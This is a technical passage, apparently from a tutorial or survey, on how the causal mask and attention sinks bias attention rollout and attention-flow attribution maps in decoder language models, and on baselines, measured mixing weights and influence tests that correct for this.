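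This baseline doesn't work for rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys instead of adding a separate positional term. Setting the queries and keys to zero also removes the effect of the rotation, which leaves uniform attention. Many current models use rotary encoding, and for them this baseline is no better than the uniform one.

We can also average the model's own rollouts over many texts of the same length. This works with any positional encoding and captures everything that depends on position, including the mask, local heads and attention sinks. For example, if every query puts half its attention on token 1 and λ is 1/2, at most 3.2% of the rollout weight can be on other tokens after 12 layers. A uniform baseline doesn't include this sink, so the ratios of most other tokens would be too low. Dividing by a corpus average mostly cancels the sink, because the average contains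 it too.

As with query-averaged maps, subtracting a corpus average removes any real influence the texts share. It also can't show why early tokens had so much weight, because it removes the effects of the mask and the sink together. Comparing the corpus average with the uniform baseline roughly shows how much training added to that weight.

### Subtracting the map of a second prompt

A baseline can also come from the same input. In *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation*, Han, Hyun and colleagues (2025) use rollout to find objects in videos from a description, such as the player who served the ball. They compute one map with a prompt that asks the model to name the object, using rollout from the prompt's last token to the video patches. They compute a second map with a prompt that asks the model to describe the background without that object.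 They then smooth both maps, subtract the background map from the object map, and set negative values to zero.

Han and colleagues introduced the subtraction to suppress attention sinks on video patches. The two maps share the same mask and patch order, so subtraction should also remove much of the slope caused by the mask. It removes the whole slope only if the slope is equally strong in both maps. If the background map has 80% of the object map's slope, a fifth of the object map's slope remains.

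The score for the resulting segmentation masks averages their overlap with the object and their accuracy at its edges, on a scale from 0 to 100. On Ref-DAVIS, a set of videos with simple descriptions, subtraction raised the score from 12.4 to 20.7 for InternVL3-8B and from 14.5 to 25.3 for Qwen2.5VL-7B. The gains were slightly smaller on ReasonVOS, whose descriptions require more reasoning. No experiment isolates the effect of the causal mask, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from correcting for attention sinks and how much from correcting for position.

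Their rollout also weights each head by its largest attention to any visual token, averaged over queries. Lin and colleagues took the maximum over all tokens, so a head with a strong sink on a text token counted heavily. Restricting the maximum to visual tokens avoids this, though not for a sink on a patch. With SAM2, a later version of SAM, drawing the final outlines, the three ways of averaging heads gave these scores for Qwen2.5VL-7B:

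| Head weighting | Ref-DAVIS | ReasonVOS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 68.4 | 56.8 |
| Maximum over all tokens | 72.9 | 60.9 |
| Maximum over visual tokens | 75.2 | 63.9 |

Head weighting doesn't address the mask, since every head has the same one. Han and colleagues also start the rollout in the middle of the model, at layer 14 of 28 for Qwen2.5VL-7B, which does reduce the mask's effect, at least indirectly. With uniform attention and λ = 1/2, multiplying 14 layers shrinks the average distance from position 1 to 1.8% of its original value, compared with 0.03% for all 28.

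Starting at layer 7 lowered the score on Ref-DAVIS from 75.2 to 69.2, which fits this explanation. Starting at layer 21 should reduce the drift further, but it also lowered the score, to 73.6, and lowered InternVL3's score from 62.8 to 55.8. Skipping layers also discards information about how the model mixed the tokens. A rollout that starts at layer 14 traces weight back to positions at that layer, whose vectors already contain content from earlier tokens.

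### Measuring the mixing weight

A baseline shows how a map differs from what the mask would produce, but it doesn't make the rollout more accurate. To improve accuracy, we can replace the usual mixing weight of 1/2 with one measured while the model processes a text.

Let r be the vectors that arrive along the residual path, and let a be the update that attention adds to them. In the February 2026 version of their paper, then titled "A Residual-Aware Theory of Position Bias in Transformers", Herasimchyk and colleagues compared the lengths of the two:

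λ = ‖a‖ / (‖r‖ + ‖a‖)

This ignores the directions of the vectors. The later version takes them into account:

λ = (‖r + a‖ + ‖a‖ − ‖r‖) / (2‖r + a‖)

The formula comes from the Shapley value, a method for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Attention contributes a length of ‖a‖ if it is added first and ‖r + a‖ − ‖r‖ if it is added second. The formula averages these two amounts and divides the average by ‖r + a‖, the length of the combined vector.

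For example, suppose r has length 10 and a has length 2. The older formula gives 0.17 whatever their directions. The newer one gives 0.17 if they point the same way, 0.11 if they are at right angles and 0 if they point in opposite directions. The 0 is questionable, because an update that cancels part of the residual vector still changes what the model computes.

Herasimchyk and colleagues tested the measured weights on ten decoders with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters. They compared rollouts with gradient-based estimates of each input token's influence on the predicted next token. The main test used 1,000 prompts of 256 tokens each from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They repeated it on two other collections, giving 30 combinations of model and collection.

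The table shows the average Wasserstein distances between rollout and influence. The second row uses blank-out influence, the change in the model's output when a token's embedding is set to zero:

| | λ = 1 | λ = 1/2 | Measured λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256 tokens, gradient influence | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 256 tokens, blank-out influence | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 2,048 tokens, gradient influence | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.10 |

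At 256 tokens, the standard weight of 1/2 is barely better than ignoring the residual path, because both rollouts have nearly collapsed. Measured weights do much better in all 30 combinations, with distances between 0.02 and 0.19. The two measures of influence were 0.06 apart, so part of the remaining distance may come from uncertainty about the target.

At 2,048 tokens, the advantage of measured weights over a fixed weight of λ = 1/2 depends on the model. With bloom-7b1, which has 30 layers and uses ALiBi, the distance was 0.15 for the fixed weight and 0.14 for measured weights. With mpt-30b, which also uses ALiBi but has 48 layers, the distances were 0.45 and 0.07. A fixed weight can thus work reasonably well for a long text in a shallower model that favours recent tokens. For all five models with rotary encoding, the fixed weight did far worse, with distances of 0.55 to 0.74 against 0.04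 to 0.12 for measured weights.

The improvement in error from 0.60 to 0.09 is less impressive than it looks, because much of it comes from avoiding collapse onto token 1. When a rollout puts nearly all its weight on token 1, its distance from the influence profile is roughly the average relative position of that influence, so an error of 0.60 means that influence was centred about 60% of the way through the text. A completely flat profile is centred at 50%, so its error could be as low as about 0.1.

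Rank correlations give stronger evidence that the measured weights also capture the shape of the profile. In the February version, the correlation with gradient influence for bloom-176b rose from −0.57 with attention-only rollout to 0.91 with the measured weights, and for mpt-7b it rose from −0.43 to 0.88. These rollouts used the older formula and attention from the positional encoding alone.

The choice of formula matters most for models with rotary encoding. On FineWeb-Edu, the average distance for the five rotary models was 0.36 with the older formula and 0.11 with the newer one. For the five ALiBi models, the averages were 0.11 and 0.09, and the older formula was better for three of them. Herasimchyk and colleagues fitted no parameters to the influence profiles, but having several reasonable formulas to choose from also allows some freedom in matching those profiles.

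They also multiplied the attention update in every layer of six models by 0.8 or 1.2 and used the newer rollout formula to predict how the influence of the first 26 and last 26 tokens would change. The predicted direction was right in all 24 cases, although four measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero. Most changes were smaller than predicted. Weakening attention in bloom-7b1 raised the last tokens' share of influence by 2.3 percentage points instead of the predicted 8.4.

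This is better evidence than the match between profiles, because a rollout could match a profile by coincidence. It also shows a limitation of holding the attention matrices fixed, because in the real model, weaker attention in one layer changes the queries and keys in the next.

These results are all averages over many texts. For the ALiBi models, the main rollouts used only the positional penalties and measured mixing weights, not the attention weights that the texts produced. The experiment therefore supports using such a rollout as a baseline more directly than it supports using rollout to explain a single text. Suppose the token at position 10 has all the influence in half the texts, and the token at position 20 has it in the other half. A map that assigned all the influence to the wrong one of these two tokens in every text would still match the average profile exactly.

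We can still measure λ on a single text and use it with that text's own attention matrices. This is more reasonable than assuming 1/2, and it reduces the drift because paths move less often. It doesn't remove the mask's effect, since every move is still towards the start. Dividing by a baseline with the same measured weights is still useful for finding which tokens stand out for their position.

### Replacing weights with contributions

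Measured mixing weights correct the balance between attention and the residual path, but rollout still divides attention's share among the tokens without accounting for the lengths of their value vectors.

ALTI, the method introduced in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, replaces attention weights with contributions based on the vectors themselves. Herasimchyk and colleagues use a similar score. Let a be the attention output at a position, and let c be the part that comes from one visible key, summed over heads. That key's score is

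‖a‖ − ‖a − c‖

or zero if this is negative. Here ‖ ‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's components. The score is the length the output would lose without that key. Dividing the scores in each row by their total gives a matrix that rollout can multiply in the usual way.

Accounting for value vectors can greatly reduce the effect of a sink. Suppose a query puts 0.9 of its attention on token 1 and 0.1 on another token, but token 1's value vector is a tenth as long as the other's. If the two vectors have no components in common, the tokens' contributions are 0.09 and 0.10, so token 1's share falls from 90% to 47%.

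Accounting for the length of value vectors does not remove the bias caused by the mask. Only token 1 can contribute to the attention output at position 1, so the first row is still (1, 0, 0, ...) whatever the length of its value vector. If token 3's value vector in the four-token example is a quarter as long as the others, and the vectors again have no components in common, two layers of contributions without a residual path give the four tokens weights of 0.57, 0.28, 0.07 and 0.08. Token 3 correctly loses weight because it contributes less, but weight still drifts towards token 1.

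The original ALTI includes the residual path in the vectors it divides up, so it estimates the balance between attention and the residual path separately at each position. This may slow the drift toward early tokens, but the matrices ALTI multiplies are still lower-triangular.

In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) adapted ALTI to language models. Their method, ALTI-Logit, starts from the logit of a possible next word, which is the model's score for that word before the final softmax. For each layer, it calculates how much each position's vector adds to or subtracts from the logit through attention. It then traces those amounts back to the input tokens using the product of the contribution matrices below that layer. If two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit, and an input token supplied half of the first vector and a quarter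 of the second, that token gets a score of 5 + 1 = 6.

Adding up the layers' contributions makes the drift weaker than in a full rollout, because updates from lower layers pass through fewer matrices. If 12 layers contribute equally, attention is uniform and λ is 1/2, the average distance from position 1 is 16% of the original, compared with 3.2% for a 12-layer rollout. The advantage shrinks if most of the logit comes from the upper layers.

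Ferrando and colleagues also score each token by its effect on the difference between the logits of two possible next words, such as "has" and "have" after "A report about the Impressionists". Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out, so a sink that carries no information about grammar should receive a score near zero. This addresses the sink, but not the matrices that trace the remaining scores back to the input.

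They tested the method on several small decoders, including GPT-2, by checking whether it ranked the word that determines the grammatically correct choice ("report" in this example) highly. ALTI-Logit did better than scores based on gradients or on removing tokens. It was about as good overall as a version that doesn't trace vectors back through the layers, and better when the deciding word was far from the prediction.

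They suggest that tracing the mixture of tokens is especially useful over longer distances. The causal mask is another possible explanation, because a distant deciding word is also an early word, and a method biased towards early words would rank it higher. Separating the two explanations would require test sentences with irrelevant words at equally early positions. The test also scores maps by the rules of grammar, which may differ from what the model actually used.

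Herasimchyk and colleagues' results for five models with rotary encoding give a more direct test of whether using contributions solves the mask problem. Their rollouts used the ALTI-style scores above. At 256 tokens, the average distance between the rollouts and gradient influence was still 0.59 with λ = 1/2, compared with 0.10 with measured mixing weights.

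## Attention flow under a causal mask

Attention flow also favours early tokens, but its bias doesn't keep growing with depth as rollout's does. With uniform attention and no residual path, flow gives each token a score proportional to the number of positions between it and the output. The slope of this relationship is the same with two layers as with eighty.

### Capacities and maximum flow

The graph has a node for every position at the input and after each layer. If query i can attend to key j, an edge leads from position j to position i in the next layer, and its capacity is the attention weight A(i, j), usually averaged over heads. A flow sends some amount along each edge so that no edge carries more than its capacity and every node between the start and the end passes on exactly what it receives (flow conservation). The maximum flow from token m to the last position is the largest amount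 that can get through.

Suppose a path has edges with weights 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. Rollout gives the path their product, 0.10. Flow treats the weights as capacities, so the path can carry 0.4, the smallest of the three. Rollout adds up the values of separate paths, but flow can't because, as Abnar and Zuidema point out, paths can overlap, and the sum might then exceed the capacity of an edge they share.

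Finding the maximum flow takes a lot of computation. For a model with d layers and n tokens, Abnar and Zuidema state that computation grows as d × n² for rollout and d² × n⁴ for flow, so doubling the length of the text multiplies it by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow. With 36 layers and 2,048 tokens, the causal graph has about 76 million edges, and a complete map for one prediction needs 2,048 separate calculations. Metzger and colleagues reported 1.4 to 2.1 seconds per predicted token for GPT-2 with a seven-word prompt. For larger cases, they suggest skipping or averaging inner layers, or merging neighbouring tokens into one node.

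### Counting the routes

Suppose all the edges have the same capacity c and the model has at least two layers. Flow from token m can reach position q through any position from m to q, and each of these has one edge into the target. The maximum flow is therefore

c(q − m + 1)

More layers don't change this, because they add no edges into the target.

Under uniform attention, each edge into position i has a capacity of 1/i. The edges into the last position, n, have the smallest capacity, 1/n, and token m's flow is (n − m + 1)/n. For four tokens, the flows are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the first token has 1,000 times the flow of the last, but only twice the flow of a token in the middle.

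There are as many visible queries as positions from m to n, so dividing by the number of visible queries removes the slope exactly, although the same division failed for rollout.

In the four-token example with two layers, token 1 can reach position 4 by four routes. The route through position 3 can carry 0.25 and the others 0.20 each, for a total of 0.85. The other tokens work the same way:

| Without a residual path | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
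| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform attention, 2 or more layers | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Example, 2 layers | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| The same, divided by visible queries | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Example, 3 or more layers | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| The same, divided by visible queries | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Token 3 comes first after the division, but its lead shrinks in the third layer because the flow has reached its maximum. All flow to the last position passes through the top layer's last row. Flow from token m can only get there through positions m to n, so it can't exceed the total weight that row puts on those positions. In the example, these totals are 1.00, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.20, and the flows equal them from three layers on.

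At the ceiling, no token can score lower than a later one, and the lower layers no longer affect the scores. Suppose the top layer of a three-layer model attends uniformly while the two layers below give token 3 double weight. The flows for tokens 1 to 4 are then 1.00, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.20. Dividing by the number of visible queries gives tokens 1, 2 and 3 the same score of 0.25, so the scores no longer reflect the lower layers' preference for token 3.

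Tang, Rönchen and colleagues may have run into this ceiling in *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (2021). To study why translation models sometimes drop a "not", they computed the flow from the decoder's layers back to the negation words in the source sentence. These models have a separate encoder that sees the whole source sentence, so the causal mask doesn't favour its early words. The average flow was between 0.70 and 0.91 whether the model translated the negation or dropped it, and its correlation with the outcome never exceeded 0.15. Tang and colleagues concluded that the information had reached the decoder. But we'd also expect flows this close to 1 if there were enough routes to fill the edges into the target, and in that case the measure couldn't have distinguished translated negations from dropped ones.

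Dividing by the number of visible queries also works poorly for attention flow when heads are local. With 36 layers of the heads that attend equally to the ten most recent tokens, again without a residual path, tokens 685 to 991 of a 1,000-token text all have a flow of exactly 1 to the last position. The division would give token 991 about 32 times the score of token 685.

### Residual edges

If we include the residual path in the capacities, as rollout does in its matrices, the last token has a wide pipe straight up to the output. No other token has one, so simple counting no longer works. With two layers and λ = 1/2, the four-token example gives:

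| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flow | 0.425 | 0.325 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| Flow divided by visible queries | 0.106 | 0.108 | 0.200 | 0.600 |
| Uniform baseline | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.625 |
| Flow divided by the baseline | 0.85 | 0.87 | 1.60 | 0.96 |

Dividing each token's flow by the number of queries that can see it ranks token 4 first by a wide margin, but only because of its residual edges. Token 3 ranks first if we instead divide by the flow under uniform attention, computed with the same depth and mixing weight.

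We don't need a maximum-flow algorithm for this baseline. With λ = 1/2 and at least two layers, the baseline for any token m before the last is the smaller of

(1 + (L − 1)(n − m)) / 2n and (2n − m + 1) / 2n

The first expression sums, over all L layers, the attention edges through which flow from token m can enter the last position's column of nodes. The second is the upper limit set by the top layer. The last token's baseline is (n + 1)/2n.

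For 36 layers and 1,000 tokens, the baseline falls from 1 for the first token to 0.52 for token 970, then drops to 0.018 for token 999 and rises to 0.50 for the last. The baseline now declines only gradually over most of the text. If we divided each token's baseline flow by the number of queries that can see it, token 970 would score about 17 times as high as token 1, and the last token 500 times as high.

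The baseline doesn't solve the ceiling problem. After six layers, the ratios in the four-token example are 1.00, 1.03, 1.07 and 0.96. Token 3 still leads, but only slightly, whereas the same division exaggerated its lead with rollout.

### The divisor for decoders

Metzger and colleagues adapted flow to decoders by keeping only the edges that the mask allows. To explain the prediction of token t, they end the flow at position t − 1, because the model predicts token t from that position's final vector. They also require any correction to satisfy what they call positional independence, meaning that if every edge has capacity c, the corrected flow should be c for every token and every target.

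Metzger and colleagues say that the bias favours later tokens because these have more incoming edges. This is compatible with Abnar and Zuidema's warning about early tokens. The expression c(q − m + 1) shows that flow grows as the target token q moves later or the source token m moves earlier, with the other held fixed. Metzger and colleagues' explanation concerns the target's position, while a map of which tokens mattered for one prediction depends on the source's position.

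Their printed divisor doesn't correct for either. With N for the number of tokens (the paper writes O for N and n for t), it is

1 + (N − (t − m)) − m

The two m's cancel, leaving 1 + N − t. This divisor is the same for every source token in any one prediction, so the ranking doesn't change. Their own condition requires a different divisor. The target is position t − 1, so the flow with equal capacities is c(t − m), and we have to divide by t − m. For the prediction after a four-token text, the divisors are 4, 3, 2 and 1, as in the first table.

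The printed formula also makes comparisons between predictions worse. With ten tokens and equal capacities, the flow from token 1 is 4c for the prediction of token 5 and 9c for the prediction of token 10. The formula divides the first by 6 and the second by 1, which gives 0.67c and 9c. Both would equal c if the result were independent of position.

This mistake may be only in the write-up, not in the software. Metzger and colleagues say their code is part of the ML2 library, but the package description of CISPA's *ML2* covers other projects and doesn't mention attention flow. It would be worth testing the code on a matrix with equal capacities before using it.

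When they applied flow to GPT-2 and DialoGPT, a model trained on Reddit conversations, the first token contributed the most regardless of the text. In one DialoGPT example, it had more than twice the flow of any other token. They suggested that DialoGPT might have learned this from the many very short posts on Reddit. The causal mask must account for some of the first token's lead, but probably not for a factor of two. With uniform attention and no residual path, the first of ten tokens has only 1.11 times the flow of the second. An attention sink could produce the rest. If the top layer's last query puts 60% of its weight on position 1, no other token can have a flow above 0.4.

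### Are flows Shapley values?

One argument for preferring flow is that its scores may be Shapley values. A contributor's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the joint payoff over all possible orders of joining. Shapley values are the only division of the payoff that meets certain fairness conditions, such as giving equal shares to two contributors who always add the same amount.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, treat the tokens in one layer as the players and the total flow as the payoff. They run the maximum-flow algorithm once on the whole graph and measure the flow out of each token. They argue that blocking one token doesn't affect the flow from the others, because tokens in the same layer have no edges between them, and that each token's outflow is therefore its Shapley value. They also argue that raw attention weights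 and rollout can't be Shapley values, and recommend flow partly for this reason.

Metzger and colleagues object that tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity further up. Suppose two tokens can each send 0.5 to the same node, but that node can only pass on 0.5. Whichever token is added first contributes 0.5, and the other adds nothing. A single run of a solver might therefore credit one token with 0.5 and the other with 0, even though they are interchangeable and each has a Shapley value of 0.25.

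Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, make a related objection. A graph can have many maximum flows, and any weighted average of two of them is another, so a token's outflow isn't well defined. They add a penalty that rises steeply as an edge gets close to empty or full, which leaves a single solution. In the example with two competing tokens, that solution has to credit each with 0.25. The ambiguity doesn't affect maps built from a separate maximum flow for each token, like those of Metzger and colleagues, because all maximum flows for a given token have the same total, even if they take different routes.

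Both repairs come with a proof that the scores are Shapley values, but the proofs show less than they seem to because both define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' scores. Metzger and colleagues add up the tokens' separate flows, and call the result trivial. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add up outflows that they have already computed. With a payoff defined this way, each member always adds its own score, so any list of numbers, including raw attention weights, would qualify as Shapley values.

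We can instead recompute the maximum flow for every group of tokens and calculate actual Shapley values. For two layers of the four-token example without a residual path, they are 0.46, 0.26, 0.23 and 0.05. These add up to 1, the most that can reach the last position, whereas the separate flows add up to 2.30. But token 1 now has twice the score of token 3. With uniform attention, the Shapley values are 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06, exactly the same as the two-layer rollout. Shapley fairness concerns how to divide the flow through a given graph, which the causal mask has already shaped.

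### Evidence for flow

Most of the evidence that flow is useful comes from encoders. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht tested several methods on five text-classification datasets by masking the highest-scoring tokens and measuring how far the probability of the predicted label fell. Averaged over the datasets, the drop was 0.36 for plain attention flow, 0.34 for raw attention and 0.30 for rollout. Multiplying the attention weights by their gradients before computing the flow raised the drop to 0.44, so a better choice of capacities helped more than replacing raw attention with flow. Their graph sends flow from all output positions at once. In a decoder, this would bring back the imbalance in how many queries can see each token.

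*RIFT* (2026) compares attention flow with the measured effect of replacing individual tokens in models with rotary position encoding. In its data, these effects hardly depended on a token's position, so by this measure nearly all of the slope in an uncorrected flow map would count as early-token bias.

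## Testing whether the remaining early-token weight is real

Suppose we have corrected a map for the mask, and the first few tokens of a prompt still score well above the rest. The remaining weight may be a part of the mask's effect that the correction missed, a learned attention sink, or real influence of those tokens on the output. Four tests help to tell these apart. The table lists them roughly from cheapest to most expensive, with the result that each source predicts:

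| | Leftover of the mask | Learned sink | Real influence of the content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffle or replace the tokens | Weight stays and follows the uniform baseline | Weight stays on one position, far above the baseline | Weight leaves the position |
| Move a passage | Every passage gains by a similar factor as it moves forward | A passage gains only if it takes over the sink's position | The passage keeps its high score |
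| Compare attention with value lengths | Ordinary values | Very short values | Ordinary values |
| Measure influence | Small effect | Small effect if we zero the value, often a large one if we redirect the attention | Large effect on particular predictions |

### Shuffling or replacing the tokens

The first test shuffles the text's tokens without changing its length. Averaging the attention maps over many shuffles removes the link between position and content, so any weight that remains at a position can't be due to the text's content there.

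In the four-token example, shuffling puts the token with double weight at each position equally often, so the average column sums equal the uniform baseline of 2.08, 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25. This holds for any single layer whose scores depend only on the key token, because each of the i visible keys in row i has an average weight of 1/i. If a real layer's shuffled profile is above the uniform baseline at the start, the mask alone can't explain the excess.

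In trained models, the excess is large. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu and colleagues fed models random tokens, and also one random token repeated throughout. These are the percentages of heads whose average attention to the first token exceeded 0.3:

| | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT2-XL | 77.0 | 70.3 | 62.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5 | 75.2 | 0 |
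| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5 | 90.1 | 0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0 | 91.2 | 0 |

Uniform attention over 64 tokens would give the first token an average weight of 0.07, so nearly all of the weight measured here is an attention sink. Most of it remains when the input has no meaningful text.

The last column suggests that running a model on one repeated token would show the mask's effect without the sink. Mistral and LLaMA encode position only by rotating queries and keys, so the repeated token has the same hidden vector at every position, and the first position no longer stands out. The remaining pattern in the map comes from the mask and the rotation. This doesn't work for GPT-2, which adds a different learned vector at each position.

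Many models start every text with a special marker. According to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), a model trained with this marker always in first place loses its attention sink when the marker is missing, while a model trained without it forms a slightly weaker sink on whatever token comes first. It is therefore best to leave the marker in place and shuffle only the tokens after it.

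Weight that remains after shuffling can still reflect real influence. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) measured influence instead of attention in four decoders: GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B. Their measure, layer conductance, gradually changes the input from all-zero embeddings to the real ones and adds up how much the resulting changes in each hidden vector contribute to the next token's score. The average profiles of influence by position were almost the same for eight natural texts and a scrambled one, with correlations above 0.99. So some positions have more influence on the output whatever words they contain.

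We can learn little about the early tokens from those correlations, because most of the weight in deeper layers is on the last position. Suppose one ten-position profile has a weight of 0.66 at the last position and 0.04 at the first, while another has 0.69 and 0.01. If the other eight weights are the same in both (0.03 six times, then 0.04 and 0.08), the correlation is 0.999, even though the first position's weight differs by a factor of four. To test early weight, we should compare the early positions directly.

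### Moving a passage

Shuffling destroys the text's meaning, so it also removes any real use the model makes of a passage. The second test moves the passage intact. The cleanest way to do this is to swap two passages of the same length, because all the other tokens keep their positions.

Here is what happens to the score of the double-weight token as we move it through the four-token example. The head's preference for it never changes:

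| Position of the token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Column sum | 2.57 | 1.57 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Column sum divided by visible queries | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Column sum divided by the uniform baseline | 1.23 | 1.45 | 1.54 | 1.60 |
| Weight in the last row | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The column sum falls by a factor of more than six, and dividing it by the number of visible queries leaves a smaller slope in the same direction. Dividing by the uniform baseline slightly reverses the slope, because the first row gives a weight of 1 to whichever token comes first, so it can't show a preference. The test can therefore detect both under-correction and over-correction without assuming which baseline is right.

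In a real model, a passage's score may change because the model uses the passage more at one position than at another, so we need to measure its influence at both positions. If attention doubles when the passage moves to the front but its influence doesn't change, the extra attention isn't evidence of extra use.

Rahimi and colleagues built this test into their measurements. They slid a ten-word window along each text one word at a time and kept only the words that had occupied all ten positions, so every position contained the same set of words. In the early layers of Llama-3 and GPT-Neo, the first two positions held more than 25% of the total influence, compared with 20% for an equal split. In all four models, content words such as nouns and verbs had a larger share of their influence at early positions than function words such as prepositions did. The mask is the same for both kinds of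 word, so this difference must come from what the models learned.

They also found that early positions matter less in deeper layers, but this doesn't mean the first words of the input matter less. Conductance in a deep layer measures the importance of the vector at a position, and the vector at position 10 already contains information from earlier words. In the final layer, the last position has all the influence because the model computes the next-token scores from that position alone. To find out how much an input token matters, we have to measure its influence at the input.

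### Comparing attention with value lengths

If the weight stays on one position, the next step is to check the length of that position's value vectors. A sink usually combines high attention with a very short value vector, whereas the mask raises the totals of early tokens regardless of their value vectors.

In LLaMA3-8B, the first token's keys are short too, and their high scores come from their direction. But the token's hidden vector is much longer than those of other tokens from the second layer on. So the length of a hidden vector or key is not a substitute for the length of the value.

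Gu and colleagues also trained small LLaMA-style models, with about 60 million parameters outside the word embeddings, to see when sinks form. Under their default settings, a sink appeared between training steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000 and then grew stronger. An untrained copy of a model is therefore a useful control, because it has the same mask but no learned sink.

In their next experiments, they gave each head an extra learned key with a value fixed at zero, so that attention to it added nothing to the output. The first token's sink disappeared, and the extra key became a sink in 73% of heads, while the prediction error stayed about the same. When they fixed the extra value's length at 20, the sink moved back to the first token. The sink evidently allowed heads to place attention without adding anything to the output.

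The softmax creates a need for such a place because it makes each query's weights sum to 1. Gu and colleagues replaced it with an unnormalised sigmoid, which scores each key separately. In a model with one billion parameters, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to 2.5%, and the prediction error rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. Both models had the same causal mask, so the mask alone doesn't produce a sink.

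A sink can also form on a token other than the first. In *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026), a fixed token placed second in every training text became the sink instead of the first token, but one placed about 16 tokens from the start did not. We should therefore check value lengths at several early positions before deciding which one to exclude.

Later work shows that a token with a short value vector can still affect the output. Suppose a query puts 0.9 of its attention on a sink whose value is zero, 0.06 on token A and 0.04 on token B. The output is then 0.06A + 0.04B, a tenth of what the query would produce from A and B alone. If the sink's weight drops to 0.8 and A and B keep their ratio, the output doubles. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) derives the general result that when the sink's value is zero, its attention weight acts as a gate that sets the strength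 of the head's output. Multiplying attention by value length would give the sink a score of zero despite this effect.

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) tests the two parts of this mechanism separately. Setting the sink's short value to zero barely changed the error on the test task, from 0.01869 to 0.01867, so the sink's content hardly mattered. Its attention weight did matter, since removing the sink as a destination and spreading its attention over the other tokens hurt performance on some queries.

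A short value vector can also affect a head's output. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) finds that sink values have structure despite their small size, and treats their contribution as a shared bias that a head adds to every token's output. Su and colleagues report that this contribution is nearly the same for all tokens in a text. A constant contribution can affect predictions, but it doesn't help explain why the model treated one text differently from another.

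Researchers still disagree about what sinks do. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes two views. A sink may be a null position that heads use when no token is relevant, or a staging area where the model stores information for later. The mask limits the second possibility for the first token, which can attend only to itself, so its vectors never contain anything from the rest of the text. If every prompt begins with the same marker, the marker's keys and values are the same in every prompt, so a high score for it can't mean that it carried information about a particular prompt.

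### Blank-out, gradients and value zeroing

The last test measures influence directly. There are three common methods, and each can mislead.

For blank-out, Herasimchyk and colleagues set a token's embedding to zero, leave all positions and the mask unchanged, and measure the absolute change in the score of the originally predicted token.

The model never saw a zero embedding in training, so part of the change may come from the unfamiliar input. Deleting the token avoids this but shifts every later token by one position. Replacing it with another plausible word gives a more natural input, but the result depends on the word chosen. Blank-out can also miss real influence when information is redundant. If a prompt contains the same instruction twice, removing only one copy may change nothing.

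A blank-out measure is also safer if it uses the change in log probability, or in the difference between two candidate tokens' scores, instead of the change in a single score. If blanking out a token adds the same amount to every possible next token's score, the probabilities stay the same, but a single-score measure would still count the change as influence.

Gradient influence is the length of the derivative of the output with respect to a token's embedding. It takes one backward pass for all tokens and needs no altered input, but it only measures the effect of very small changes to the embedding. A model's answer may barely change when the embedding of "not" shifts slightly, but reverse when the word is removed.

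Oh and Schuler (2023) point out in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* that gradients also shrink when the model is confident. For a predicted token with probability p, the derivative of p with respect to that token's score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. If we average raw gradients over many prompts, as Herasimchyk and colleagues do, an uncertain prompt can therefore count about 25 times as much as a confident one. This probably didn't distort their averages much, because their blank-out measure doesn't have this problem and gave profiles close to the gradient profiles. It is still worth dividing each prediction's gradients by their total before comparing predictions on a single text.

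*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced value zeroing, which removes a token's content from one layer at a time. We replace the token's value vectors with zeros in all heads, keep the queries, keys and attention weights unchanged, and recompute the layer's output at the position of interest. The score is the cosine distance between the new output and the original. It includes the effects of the residual path, normalisation and the feed-forward block, which attention maps leave out.

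Blank-out changes a token's input, which also changes its query and key, and so the attention pattern we wanted to explain. Value zeroing was designed to avoid this problem. In tests with BERT, value zeroing gave more weight than attention did to the words that determine grammatical agreement. Raw attention did worse than random scores.

But BERT has no causal mask. In a decoder, each layer's matrix of value-zeroing scores is lower-triangular, so multiplying these matrices together would bring back rollout's drift towards the first token. To measure a token's effect on the final output, we should instead zero its value vectors in every layer during a single run and record how the prediction changes.

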